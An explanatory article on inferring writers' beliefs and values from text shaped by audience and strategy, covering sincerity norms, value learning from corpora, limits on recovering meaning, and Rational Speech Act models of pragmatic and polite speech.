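# Inferring a writer's actual values from text shaped by audience, hedging and strategy

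## What a text says, what its writer believes and what its writer values

Inferring a writer's values from text means working out what the writer believes and cares about from what they wrote. Linguists, psychologists and economists have long studied parts of this problem, mostly as a question about how people understand one another. It has also become a practical problem in AI research, because some researchers hope that a machine could learn what humans value by reading what they have written. The inference is difficult because people write to please, persuade, joke and protect themselves as well as to report what they think.

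The sentence "She is the most gifted teacher I have ever met" is fairly good evidence that the writer admires her when it appears on an unsigned note in a school's suggestion box, since the writer has little to gain by it. It is weaker evidence in a letter of recommendation, because nearly all such letters are warm. The safest conclusion there is that the writer wants her to get the job and does not expect to be embarrassed if she does. In an advertisement for a tutoring company, the sentence shows what the company thinks parents will pay for, and the copywriter may never have met her. If a pupil posts it an hour after she lost the class's exam papers, the pupil is being sarcastic and thinks badly of her, at least at that moment.

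The *literal content* of a text is what its words mean by dictionary and grammar. In all four places, it is that the writer has met no teacher more gifted. The *expressed stance* is the position for or against something that a text appears to take, and in the pupil's post it is the opposite of the literal content. Often the literal content is plain but the stance is unclear. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, labelled tweets for their writers' views on pandemic lockdowns. One popular tweet reported that staying at home with children is more stressful than going to work. Someone who shares it may oppose lockdowns or may just be tired, and many of the exhausted parents in the data supported lockdowns.

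*Private belief* is what the writer takes to be true, whether or not they write it. The advertisement's stance is in the teacher's favour, but the copywriter may have no belief about her at all. A *value* is something the writer cares about for its own sake and trades off against other things. Two head teachers might both sincerely believe that she is gifted, one because her pupils pass their exams and the other because they enjoy school. Their letters could match word for word, and the difference in their values would show only if she proposed to drop exam practice.

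The step from belief to value is easy to skip, partly because few people in the field define "value". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that research on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want, rarely tries to define values. People who take opposite stances can also share a value. In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations in Corpora*, Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 write comments for and against standardised admission tests, and their software found strong support for fair admissions on both sides. They warn users against attributing the values the software extracts to a text's author.

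### Why an assertion is evidence of belief

Readers mostly take a plain statement as a sign of what its writer thinks, even though people can easily say things they don't believe. The philosopher G. E. Moore gave an example that shows readers are right to do this. Consider "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence may well be true, since it often rains without a given person believing it. A friend could say the same thing about Robin, and Robin could say it tomorrow about herself today. It sounds absurd only when Robin asserts it about herself now. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sets out Moore's explanation, which is that anyone who asserts something implies that she believes or knows it. Robin's sentence is consistent, but its second half denies the belief she implies by asserting the first.

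Philosophers have proposed rules for when a person may assert something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* lists the main candidates: assert only what is true, only what you know, only what you have good reason to believe, or only what you believe. The last, the *sincerity norm*, matters most here. In odd cases, an assertion can satisfy one rule and break another. Someone who has read the inspection reports for a glass skywalk, but still steps back from the edge expecting it to give way, has good reason to believe it is safe but may not believe it. If assertion required only good reasons, a reader could infer from her saying "it is safe" that she had evidence for it, but not that she believed it.

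People can also break a norm, and a liar relies on others keeping it. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker expresses a belief by intending the audience to take the words as a reason to think the speaker holds it, which a liar also does. A more careful deceiver can tell the truth to a reader who expects a lie. People can also believe what they say and still be dishonest. In the encyclopedia's supplement *Belief and Assertion*, a speaker truthfully reports that a blue Lincoln Continental was outside Mrs Jones's house last night, in order to plant a false suspicion. Conversely, a man known for exaggerating misleads nobody when he says that Lisa danced with every guy at the party and expects his friends to understand "many". For reasons of this kind, Neri Marsili treats sincerity as a matter of degree in *Sincerity and Insincerity* (2026), with a grey area in which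 people are partially sincere.

In other cases the norm does not apply. If a teacher asks Robin to read "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet and comment on it, she can add "but I don't believe that" and nobody will find it strange, because she never vouched for the line. Actors, novelists writing a villain's speech and people playing a role in an online game do not vouch for their words either. An ironic writer expects the reader to reject the sentence she writes.

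A writer's beliefs are harder to infer from advocacy than from irony. A lawyer's brief consists of real assertions, and a court can punish false ones, but everyone involved knows that the lawyer would have argued the other side for the other client. A reader who recognizes irony learns what the writer thinks, while a reader who knows that a text is a lawyer's brief learns what the client wants but not whether the lawyer believes the argument.

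### Learning values from a corpus

*Value learning* means training or designing an AI system to learn what people value from evidence such as their choices or writings. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gave an early statement of the idea. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes his argument that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, that the program might fit its makers' intentions poorly, and that it is therefore worth asking how to build a system that learns what to value. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, writing for the discussion site Edge, was hopeful that there would be enough evidence to learn from. He pointed out that most of what people have written and filmed is about human actions and our attitudes to them, and he imagined machines exploring our literature and history before they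 did anything serious.

*Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) used stories to give an artificial agent an initial bias towards acceptable behaviour, and *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text* (2024) turned ordinary documents into training data meant to teach a model the values those documents express. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) accepts that people naturally express values through language, but warns that unstructured text is also shaped by things that are neither norms nor values.

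In *inverse reinforcement learning*, Russell's preferred method, a machine infers a person's goals from their actions. A household robot, for example, might infer from its owner's morning routine that the owner wants coffee. Writing is also an action, so applying the method to the advertisement should show that the copywriter wants to sell tutoring. A system that takes the sentence literally would instead record that the copywriter admires the teacher, confusing what the copywriter wrote with why they wrote it. The difficulty seems to be that avoiding this mistake requires knowing or guessing the writer's purpose. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model makes that guess explicit by modeling the words as the choice of a writer with a goal.

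A corpus, the body of text from which a language model learns, seldom records what its writers actually believed or valued. Its documents include letters, briefs, jokes and sales copy, written for particular readers who mostly knew what kind of text they were reading. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, accepts that training gives a model no direct evidence of the writers' states of mind. He argues that a model can still infer them to a degree, because it predicts the next word better if it represents what sort of person, with what goals, probably wrote the words so far.

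That is plausible, and Moore's paradox offers a small test of it. Zheng and colleagues asked 12 language models whether Robin's odd sentence made sense. The models accepted it more often when she was reading half of it from a worksheet, by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and 40 when they did not. Their answers therefore reflected whether the sincerity norm applied. But Zheng and colleagues also asked each model what a speaker in various states of mind would say, and separately what state of mind lay behind a given remark. For most models the two sets of answers were inconsistent, and the written reasoning often cited a remembered rule about the paradox. Eleven of the models had openly available weights and the twelfth was Claude Haiku 5.5, so larger proprietary models may do better. The prompt also mentioned the worksheet, and a corpus usually lacks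 that kind of context.

How much does the missing setting cost? Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, give an exact answer for one kind of inference. Let M be the meaning a writer intends, U the words, and C the context, which covers everything apart from those words. Let H stand for uncertainty measured in bits. Then

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

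A reader who has only the words is uncertain about the intended meaning. Knowing the context would remove some of that uncertainty, and the rest would remain. Cheng and Cotterell prove that the total uncertainty sets an upper limit on how often any system can recover the intended meaning from the words, however much text it has learned from.

The teacher sentence shows why more text does not help. Suppose it appears equally often in the four places, so that the writer means praise three times in four and mockery once. A reader who sees only the sentence has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about which the writer means. The best guess is praise, which is wrong a quarter of the time. Seeing a million more copies in the same proportions would not reduce the uncertainty, but knowing where the sentence appeared would remove it.

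Cheng and Cotterell's result needs to be applied with care. They count earlier conversation and surrounding text as context, and a system that reads whole documents recovers some of that context, for example from a letterhead or hashtag. Their natural-language tests covered colour names and the pronouns that Mandarin speakers leave out. On television subtitles, a crude rule that used the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I" was right 85% of the time. The accuracy ceiling was about 93%. The language models they tried, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, barely improved on the crude rule.

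The more serious limit here is that knowing what a writer meant is only a step toward knowing what she believes. Cheng and Cotterell assume that little uncertainty about meaning remains once a reader has both the words and the context, since people generally understand each other. This is reasonable for meaning but fails for belief, because a reader who knows that the sentence comes from an advertisement knows exactly what the copywriter meant but nothing about what she thinks of the teacher.

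Outsiders cannot easily find out what mixture of letters, advertisements and jokes a given model has learned from. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audited what developers disclose about pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from its main corpus, for 41 models in 17 families. The developer of the first Llama model named its data sources and gave their proportions. The audit found that fuller documentation of how a developer prepared a corpus is not necessarily more specific about where the text came from.

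### What could check an inference

To check whether a reader or a machine has correctly inferred a writer's view, a researcher needs other evidence of that view. Anonymous answers are the obvious candidate because anonymity removes the audience the writer might want to please, and experimenters use it to measure the gap between public and private opinion. But it also removes the penalty for answering carelessly or falsely. Online polls that anyone can join for a reward attract people who, according to Pew Research Center, make no effort to answer truthfully and click through as fast as they can. In February 2022, Pew asked people in such a poll whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of the adults under 30 said they did, though the true share rounds to zero. Screening doesn't reliably fix the problem. In Pew's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In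 Polls* (2026), one of three methods, matching respondents to voter files, increased the error by throwing out valid answers. Bogus answers distort results most for rare attitudes, where careless clicks can outnumber the people who hold the view. Even careful respondents may misstate their views because they doubt that the poll is anonymous or want to think well of themselves.

Joseph and colleagues show how hard it is to treat even ordinary survey answers as the truth when checking a reading of a text. They studied 1,129 people who had answered surveys in 2020 and early 2021 and volunteered their Twitter handles, and used tweets to judge each person's stance on Donald Trump, lockdowns, masks or vaccines. Excluding neutral answers, about 30% of those who looked pro-vaccine or pro-mask on Twitter had given the opposite answer in the survey, as had about 25% of those who looked anti-Trump.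 These rates probably overstate the everyday mismatch, because the sample deliberately included about as many people with minority views as with majority views.

Some people had changed their minds, for instance by getting a vaccine they had earlier refused. But this cannot explain all the mismatches, because two surveys of the same person agreed more often than a survey and a tweet did, regardless of the time between them. The mismatches leaned liberal, as Twitter did, which is consistent with people adjusting their tweets to suit their audience, but also with annotators misreading the tweets. Joseph and colleagues decline to call either measure the best one, and their data do not show which is better.

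Someone who must bet money on whether the teacher's pupils will pass has a reason to consult her real opinion, because a false answer could lose her money. Choices are less clear evidence of values, because every choice depends on both what a person wants and what she thinks will happen. A woman who gives nothing to a famine charity may not care about famine, may think the charity wastes its money, or may be short of money herself. If an experimenter is watching, a person may also give partly to make a good impression. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) notes that the standard methods of inferring values from choices also assume that people act effectively to get what they want. Russell himself, however, calls humans "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed".

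One can also ask the writer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, had 123 people submit 729 of their own social media posts and mark the emotions in each from a list of 27, plus "neutral". Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of the author's labels that a reader finds with the share of the reader's labels that are right. Readers who shared the author's age group, sex and race scored 0.32, other readers 0.28 and the models 0.40. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and a list of 28 options makes low scores likely.

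The labels writers gave their own posts also have weaknesses. Writers chose which posts to submit, and some posts were up to a year old, long enough for them to forget how they had felt. The instructions asked which emotions the post *expressed*, so a writer who had faked delight at a colleague's promotion could correctly tick "joy". Writers who hid something in a post would also have reason to hide it from the researchers.

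Documents that their writers believed were private, such as diaries or internal emails that later come out in court, avoid that problem because the writers did not know that anyone would use them as a check. But even private writing usually has a reader. An employee who emails a colleague may be flattering him, and a diarist may be making her case to future readers or to herself. Researchers get these documents through lawsuits, leaks and heirs, so the documents over-represent people in trouble and people whose families kept things. Using them also raises a question of consent.

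All of these checks are less reliable when the writer is wrong about herself. A survey records what Joseph and colleagues call "self-perceived" attitudes, as do a later label and most diaries. The woman on the skywalk would tell a pollster that it is safe, yet she walks as if it were not. The problem is worse with values, because many people have never had to rank the things they care about. A head teacher may honestly write that happiness matters more to her than exam results, and discover the first time the results fall that it does not. A reader who took her letter as an accurate report of her values would have been wrong, even though she meant what she wrote.

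## Working back from a choice of words to a state of mind

A choice of words is evidence about a writer because she could have written something else. If a head teacher writes that some of her school's policies are fair, most readers will conclude that she thinks some of them are not, although her sentence would also be true if every policy were fair. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such conclusions by pointing out that people expect one another to cooperate, in particular by saying as much as is useful. A head teacher who thought all the policies were fair could have said so in the same number of words.

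Grice's account, stated in prose, could predict the direction of a reader's inference but not its strength. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned it into a calculation, now known as the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model. The reader in this model works out what a sensible writer would say in each state of mind she might be in, then infers which state best explains the words she chose.

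### The basic model

Let s be a state the writer might want to convey, u a wording, and P(s) the probability the reader gives to s before reading anything, which is the reader's *prior*. The calculation starts from a *literal reader*, who takes words at their dictionary meaning:

L(s | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(s) × P(s)

Here ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if the wording is true in state s and 0 if it is false, and ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. Literal readers give the reasoning a place to start, even if no such readers exist. Without them, the writer would think about a reader who thinks about the writer, and so on without end.

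The writer prefers wordings that would lead a literal reader to the right state without much effort on her part. The *utility* of a wording is

U(u; s) = ln L(s | u) − C(u),

where ln is the natural logarithm and C(u) is the cost of the wording, such as its length. She then chooses among the available wordings with probability

W(u | s) = exp(α × U(u; s)) / Σ exp(α × U(u′; s)),

where the sum runs over every wording u′ she could have used. This rule, the *softmax*, makes better wordings more likely without making the best one certain. The *rationality parameter* α sets how reliably she picks the best. When α is close to 0 she picks almost at random among the true wordings, and when it is large she nearly always picks the most useful one.

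Finally, the *pragmatic reader* works backwards from the words by Bayes' rule:

R(s | u) ∝ W(u | s) × P(s)

A state gains probability to the extent that it would have led the writer to these words.

Suppose the head teacher believes either that some but not all of the policies are fair or that all of them are, and the reader gives each state a prior of 1/2. She can write "some of the policies are fair" or "all of the policies are fair". Neither sentence carries a penalty, and α is 1. "Some" is true in both states, so the literal reader still gives each 1/2. "All" is true in only one, so the literal reader becomes certain of that state.

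If she thinks all the policies are fair, "some" has a utility of ln(1/2) and "all" a utility of ln(1). Their exponentials are 1/2 and 1, so she writes "some" with probability 1/3 and "all" with probability 2/3. If she thinks only some are fair, "all" is false and she writes "some" every time. The pragmatic reader who sees "some" compares 1 × 1/2 with 1/3 × 1/2 and gives "not all" a probability of 3/4.

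The direction of this inference is more certain than its size, which depends on α. With α at 4, the probability would be about 0.94. With α close to 0, it would still be about 2/3, because a writer who thinks all the policies are fair has two true sentences to choose from and would use "some" only about half the time.

The basic model also builds in the sincerity norm. A literal reader gives a state no probability if the words are false in it, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so the writer never chooses words she takes to be false. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) point out in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* that she also avoids any statement she is not certain of. If she has read only half of the policies and found them fair, she will not write "all", and her "some" is then weak evidence that any policy is unfair. Goodman and Frank (2016),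 in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, describe an experiment on the sentence "some of the letters had checks inside", which varied whether the speaker had opened all the letters. People's readings shifted with what the speaker could have known, much as the model predicted. A reader therefore recovers the writer's belief first, and anything the reader infers about the policies themselves depends on how much she knew.

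### When the reader does not know the goal

People also write to comfort, insult or flirt, and a reader often can't tell which goal a writer had. Goodman and Frank's extension of the model handles this by inferring the state and the kind of writer together. Writing g for the writer's goal,

R(s, g | u) ∝ W(u | s, g) × P(s) × P(g).

Suppose a man reviews a friend's book and calls it "great". If he liked it, he would write "great" with probability 0.9. If he disliked it, he would still write "great" with probability 0.05 if frank and 0.85 if kind. Before reading the review, the reader assigns probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations of liking or disliking the book and being frank or kind.

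| Did he like the book? | Frank or kind? | Chance of writing "great" | Probability once he has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Frank | 0.90 | 0.333 |
| Yes | Kind | 0.90 | 0.333 |
| No | Frank | 0.05 | 0.019 |
| No | Kind | 0.85 | 0.315 |

Adding the first two rows gives a probability of about 0.67 that he liked the book. It would be 0.95 if the reader knew he was frank and 0.51 if she knew he was kind. Adding the second and fourth rows shows that the same word also raises the probability that he is kind from 0.5 to about 0.65.

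Before the review, whether he liked the book and whether he is kind were independent, since in this example kind and frank people like books equally often. The word "great" connects them because either liking the book or being kind could have produced it. If a mutual friend tells the reader that he is kind, the probability that he liked the book drops from 0.67 to 0.51, because his kindness is enough to explain the word. If the friend says instead that he hated the book, the probability that he is kind rises to 0.94. This reasoning is called *explaining away*, because confirming one possible cause of the evidence makes the other less likely. People ordinarily discount praise in the same way, as with the letter of recommendation for the gifted teacher.

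More reviews would mostly help the reader judge what kind of man he is. Suppose he reviews five different books and calls all of them "great". The reader should now be about 95% sure that he is kind, but the probability that he liked any particular one of them has fallen to 0.53. His praise becomes less informative as it accumulates. She would learn more from a single review that didn't use the word, which would raise the chance that he is frank from 0.5 to 0.81.

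The inference about g may be more useful to someone interested in values than the inference about the book. The man seems to care about being kind to authors, and he has revealed this without saying so. But g is only his goal in writing this review. He may be kind because he cares about his friend's feelings or because he expects the friend to review him next, and either motive could produce exactly the numbers in the table.

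### What the reader has to supply

All these calculations need a list of the wordings the writer might have used as well as the text itself, and the choice of list can strongly affect the answer. Suppose the head teacher could also have written "some but not all of the policies are fair". If the model doesn't penalize that wording for its length, she uses plain "some" a third of the time whether or not all the policies are fair, so the pragmatic reader can infer nothing from it and the probability of "not all" returns to 1/2. With a penalty of about 1.4, she uses the longer wording less often and the probability of "not all" rises to 2/3. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, defends this use of penalties, called costs, which lets the short and long wordings coexist as ways of saying the same thing.

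There is some evidence that readers consider what else a writer could have said and how much money or effort it would have taken. Degen reports that people find "some" a less natural description of a small set when number words such as "two" and "three" are available. In experiments that Goodman and Frank review, readers changed their interpretations when some messages cost the sender more money or took longer to type. The alternatives are harder to list outside the laboratory. For a sentence in a letter of recommendation, they include stronger praise, fainter praise and leaving the subject out, and how strong each of them is depends on custom. A corpus contains the wordings people chose but not the others they considered, although similar letters give some idea of what was possible.

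The reader's priors matter just as much. If she starts 90% sure that all the policies are fair, reading "some" in the original two-sentence example raises the probability of "not all" only from 0.10 to 0.19. Priors about people can decide her conclusion even when she has unlimited text. A frank reviewer who likes 97% of the books he reads would write "great" as often as a kind reviewer who likes half of them. A reader who has only the word counts could never tell the two apart, so she will believe whichever explanation she found more plausible to begin with.

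Third, she supplies the list of goals. If she adds the possibility that the reviewer is paid, gives the three goals equal priors, and assumes that a paid reviewer writes "great" 95% of the time whatever he thinks, the probability that he liked the book falls from 0.67 to 0.60. A reader who has never heard of paid reviews will leave out that possibility and trust the review too much, and she cannot detect the mistake from the formula. Scontras and colleagues describe a model of polite speech that infers a speaker's goals when given the true state, and the true state when given the goals, but a reader of a large corpus usually knows neither. Choosing the goals also means choosing a utility function, and Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026) note in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* that the usual one, which rewards informing the listener, does not extend naturally to adversarial settings such as cross-examination.

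### How well the model stands up

The model owes much of its reputation to Frank and Goodman's original experiment. They showed each of 745 people one set of three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. Some participants bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object, and others on which object a speaker meant by a word such as "blue". With equal priors, the model gives "blue" a 0.6 probability of meaning the blue square and 0.4 of meaning the blue circle, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle". A separate group guessed which object a speaker meant by an unknown word, and their guesses served as the priors. The model's predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.98 for choosing words and 0.99 for interpreting them. The second correlation fell to 0.87 when cases where the model predicted 0 or 100 were excluded.

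Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, showed that the correlation for interpretation is much weaker evidence than it looks. Reasoning about the speaker could single out one object in only about 17% of the original items. In most of the others, either the word alone identified the object or reasoning couldn't identify it. They ran new versions of the task, the first with 3,374 participants, and compared RSA with a literal reader model that used only word meanings and priors. RSA fitted well, with a correlation of 0.87, but no better than the literal reader model.

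The people choosing words behaved as the model predicted. When one word was more informative, they chose it 97% of the time if it named a shape and 89% if it named a colour. The people interpreting the words mostly failed to take advantage of this. For recovering a writer's views, it is better that the model fits speakers than listeners, because a machine needs an accurate account of how people write but does not have to read as people do. Still, picking one of two labels for a fish or a boot, with no reason to mislead anyone, is very different from writing a letter of recommendation. Goodman and Frank accept that real speakers work under time pressure, make mistakes and often say more than they need to. They present RSA as a model of what listeners assume, perhaps optimistically, about speakers.

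A good fit to averages can also hide large differences between people. *Reasoning in Reference Games* (Franke and Degen, 2016) found that a model allowing for different kinds of reasoner predicted its data better than one in which everybody reasons alike. According to estimates given in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* (Duff, Mayn and Demberg, 2026), about 30% of Franke and Degen's 51 readers took messages literally, 56% read them as if the sender chose any true message at random, and only 14% reasoned about an informative sender, as the standard model assumes. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (Mayn and Demberg, 2026) found similar variation among 254 people. Those who were better at logical reasoning or at judging other people's states of mind drew more of the pragmatic inferences.

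Duff and colleagues argue that such results reflect how people approach an unfamiliar game more than what they are capable of. They say people try a simple strategy first and think further only when experience gives them a reason to. In a follow-up experiment, people who kept searching longer for a solution did draw more of the inferences, though some of the data did not match the quantitative predictions. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that people *can* reason as RSA describes, but it gives less support to assuming that a particular reader did so, or that a writer could count on it.

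Critics also have grounds to suspect that the model fits because researchers adjust it until it does. Scontras and colleagues say that α generally has no direct theoretical interpretation, and that most models set it somewhere between 0 and 20. Changing the number of rounds of "she thinks that he thinks" in the model can also offset a change in α, so the data may not determine either. This criticism doesn't apply to the original experiment, because Frank and Goodman fixed α at 1 in advance. Defenders of later models usually reply by comparing rival models on how well each predicts the data, averaged over all the parameter values it allows. A model that succeeds only at a few carefully chosen values then scores badly. That is a fair answer for an experiment with hundreds of responses, but someone reading a single letter doesn't have that kind of data to estimate α.

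Researchers have also changed the model's structure after its predictions failed. People are nearly certain that marbles sink in a pool, but when told that "some of the marbles sank," they conclude that some did not. The basic model predicts that they will still believe all of them sank. Degen and two colleagues revised the model so that its simulated reader could suspect something abnormal about the situation, and its predictions then tracked people's answers.

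RSA makes a stranger prediction when the reader has a strong prior. Suppose the reader is 90% sure that all the policies are fair, and the writer could also say "some but not all" at no extra utterance cost. A writer who thought some were unfair would avoid plain "some", because a literal reader with that prior would take it to mean all. Reading "some" should therefore *lower* the probability of "not all", from 0.10 to about 0.02. *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework* (2022) reports a test that found no evidence of such effects in people. The basic model could avoid predicting them only with implausible utterance costs, and a revised model with a constraint that blocks the effect fitted best. Particular versions of RSA can therefore fail, but the framework as a whole is much harder to refute, because a researcher can nearly always add another variable.

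The most important objection to using RSA models on real texts is that they cover only small, simplified situations. The modeller lists a handful of states and wordings, specifies which wordings are true in which states, and usually considers a single sentence. Scontras and colleagues admit that the field has no settled practice for choosing the alternative wordings. Exact Bayesian calculation also becomes unmanageable as the lists grow. Degen replies that researchers have begun to combine RSA with neural language models, which can supply the wordings and their meanings, and that the combination has worked for describing images and giving spatial instructions.

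Those successes are encouraging, but a researcher can check whether a listener picked the right picture or reached the right room, and cannot check a writer's opinion the same way. A language model could easily list a hundred things the man might have written in his book review instead of "great". To infer his opinion from that list, it would still need to know how often a person who disliked the book would write each of them, and the reviews do not record who disliked the book.

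## Politeness

Much of the evidence for mathematical models of polite speech comes from experiments in which the experimenter makes up a person's real opinion instead of having to guess it. For example, she tells participants that Ann thinks Bob's poem is terrible and asks them what Ann would say to him.

Linguists often explain politeness in terms of *face*, the public self-image that people try to protect in themselves and in others. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler et al., 2020) models politeness as a tradeoff between three goals. A polite writer wants to inform her reader, make him feel good, and appear both honest and kind. If he shows her a good poem, she can do all three by saying it is good. If the poem is bad, honesty and kindness conflict, and what she says depends on how much weight she gives each goal.

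### Three goals in one formula

In the model, Ann's opinion s is a rating from zero to three hearts. She can say "it was" or "it wasn't", followed by "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing", which gives her eight possible remarks. The utility of a remark u is

U(u; s) = ω_inf × ln R(s | u) + ω_kind × Σ R(s′ | u) V(s′) + ω_self × ln R(φ | u) − C(u).

R stands for Bob's beliefs after he hears the remark. The ω_inf term is the informational goal from the basic RSA model, and it is high when Bob assigns high probability to Ann's real rating. The ω_kind term is the average rating Bob will infer, because V(s′) is the number of hearts. This term does not depend on Ann's real opinion, so flattery earns the same reward whether the poem is good or bad.

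The ω_self term covers self-presentation. φ is the mixture of motives Ann wants Bob to see in her, from 0 (caring only about being kind) to 1 (caring only about informing him). The term is high when her remark makes Bob think she probably has this mixture. C(u) is a penalty on the remark, and it is larger for negation, which adds a word. The three weights sum to 1, and Ann chooses her remark by the softmax rule.

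Bob knows that people can be both kind and honest, so he imagines a simpler Ann who gives weight φ to informing a literal reader and 1 − φ to pleasing him, and who does not think about her image. He then infers her opinion and her motives together, as the reader of the book review did. The real Ann chooses her words expecting Bob to reason this way. The model could add a cleverer Bob who anticipates this, but Yoon and colleagues think people reserve such reasoning for very special relationships.

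Another change makes white lies possible. The basic RSA model never lets a writer say what she believes is false. Here the meanings are graded, based on 51 people's judgements of which remarks fit which ratings, so a writer can call a bad poem "amazing", although doing so is very uninformative.

Now suppose the poem deserves no hearts. Ann should say "terrible" to inform Bob and "amazing" to please him. "It wasn't terrible" does neither well. Taken literally, it denies what she thinks, and it is faint praise, since a literal reader would infer about 1.5 hearts. "It wasn't amazing" looks like a better compromise, because it is true of a bad poem and milder than "terrible".

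"It wasn't terrible" appeals to Ann only when she cares what Bob will think of her. If she wanted only to inform him, she would have said something shorter and more precise, and if she wanted only to please him, she would have praised more, so Bob can explain her odd choice by supposing that she cares about both. Wanting to look purely honest would favour "terrible", and wanting to look purely kind would favour "amazing". In the simulations, only a wish to project a balance of the two, with φ at 0.3, favoured "wasn't terrible" and "wasn't bad".

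### What people expect Ann to say

Yoon and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, then tested the model on 202 people in the United States. Each person read 12 scenarios, one for every combination of four ratings and three goals. Ann wanted to give accurate feedback, to make Bob feel good, or both, and participants chose what Ann would most likely say. The instructions did not mention Ann's image. When Ann had both goals, people chose negated remarks more often as the poem got worse, and this pattern was stronger than with either goal alone.

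The full model explained 97% of the variance in people's choices, compared with 92% for the version without self-presentation and 83% for the version with information alone. These percentages are inflated for every version because people almost never chose some of the remarks, and those zeros are easy to predict. Yoon and colleagues therefore rely on Bayes factors, which penalize a model that fits only at carefully chosen parameter values. The natural log of the Bayes factor favouring the full model was 25 against the version without self-presentation and 275 against information alone. Only the full model reproduced people's strong preference for "wasn't terrible" and "wasn't bad" when the poem deserved no hearts and Ann had both goals.

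The closest rival model left out the speaker's kindness but kept her wish to look kind, and it still explained 96% of the variance. Nearly all the choices therefore fit a speaker who doesn't mind how Bob feels as long as he thinks well of her. The full model was still favored by a factor of about 69,000, but establishing that took some 2,400 choices with the opinions and goals known, so a reader with only one polite letter cannot tell whether its writer is kind or just wants to seem kind.

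The fitted weights are also harder to interpret than they look.

| Ann's assigned goal | Informing (ω_inf) | Kindness (ω_kind) | Self-presentation (ω_self) | Projected mixture (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Be kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Kindness gets its highest weight when Ann is meant to be kind, as expected. But self-presentation has the largest weight in every row, even when her only assigned goal is to inform. The weights can't be compared directly, because kindness is measured in hearts and the other terms in logarithms of probabilities, so this doesn't show that people care more about their image than about the truth. The weights also depend on which goals the modeller included. When Ann's goal is to inform, the same answers give informing a weight of 0.36 in the full model, 0.77 without the kindness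 term and 0.82 without self-presentation.

The advance registration counts in the model's favour, particularly because earlier versions had failed. *I won't lie, it wasn't amazing* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2017) already modelled a speaker who wanted her listener to infer both her opinion and her motives, but it combined these into a single goal. It predicted that she would say "it wasn't amazing" about a bad performance when she wanted to convey both motives, but people chose "it wasn't terrible". Readers in a pilot study took both remarks to mean about two hearts out of five, so the difference between them seems to have little to do with the opinion they convey. The 2020 model separated the goals and then passed a test on new data.

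Both experiments have the same weakness as evidence about real writers. Participants chose what Ann would say to Bob from a list of remarks, without reading a poem themselves or risking a friendship.

### From the remark back to the opinion

Predicting a remark from a known opinion and goal is much easier than inferring the opinion from the remark when the reader knows neither. There is little evidence that the model can help with the harder task.

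*Talking with tact* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2016) compared people's judgments with the predictions of an earlier model that had no self-presentation term. In one experiment, the researchers told 35 people what Bob had said about Ann's cake and whether he was trying to be honest, nice or mean, then asked how many hearts out of five he really gave it. The model explained 91% of the variance in the average answers, and 97% when the "mean" condition was excluded. In another experiment, 45 people learned Bob's real rating and his remark, and judged how likely he was to be pursuing each goal. The model explained 82% of the variance in those judgments. The researchers always supplied either Bob's goal or his rating, so neither experiment tested what people infer from the remark alone.

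When Bob was trying to be nice, participants discounted his praise, and the more lavish the praise, the more they discounted it. They took "bad" at face value whether he was trying to be nice or honest. When he was trying to be mean and said "amazing", they concluded that the cake was below average, presumably because they heard sarcasm, which the model did not account for.

"Amazing" is harder to interpret than "terrible" because it has two good explanations. The poem may be excellent, or the writer may be kind, in which case her praise is weak evidence about the poem. A kind writer would rarely say "terrible", so the word suggests both that the poem is bad and that she is being frank. When the book reviewer from the previous section wrote "great", the probability that he liked the book was 0.67. Had he written anything else, the probability that he disliked it would have been 0.85. This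 reasoning assumes that the reader can rule out malice, since a rival may say "terrible" either because the poem is bad or because he wants to hurt the poet.

Lumer and Buschmeier (2022) came closer to ordinary reading in *Modeling Social Influences on Indirectness in a Rational Speech Act Approach*. They doubted that a listener could easily know or guess a speaker's goal, so they told 84 German speakers only what Sue had said and who she had said it to. Participants took "großartig" ("amazing") to mean an average of 4.80 hearts out of five when Sue said it to a close friend, and 3.69 when she said it to a boss she dreaded. For "schrecklich" ("terrible"), the averages were 1.18 with the friend and 1.11 with the boss. The listener's identity therefore greatly affected how participants interpreted praise but hardly affected how they interpreted blame, although the scale's minimum of one heart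 left little room for lower ratings.

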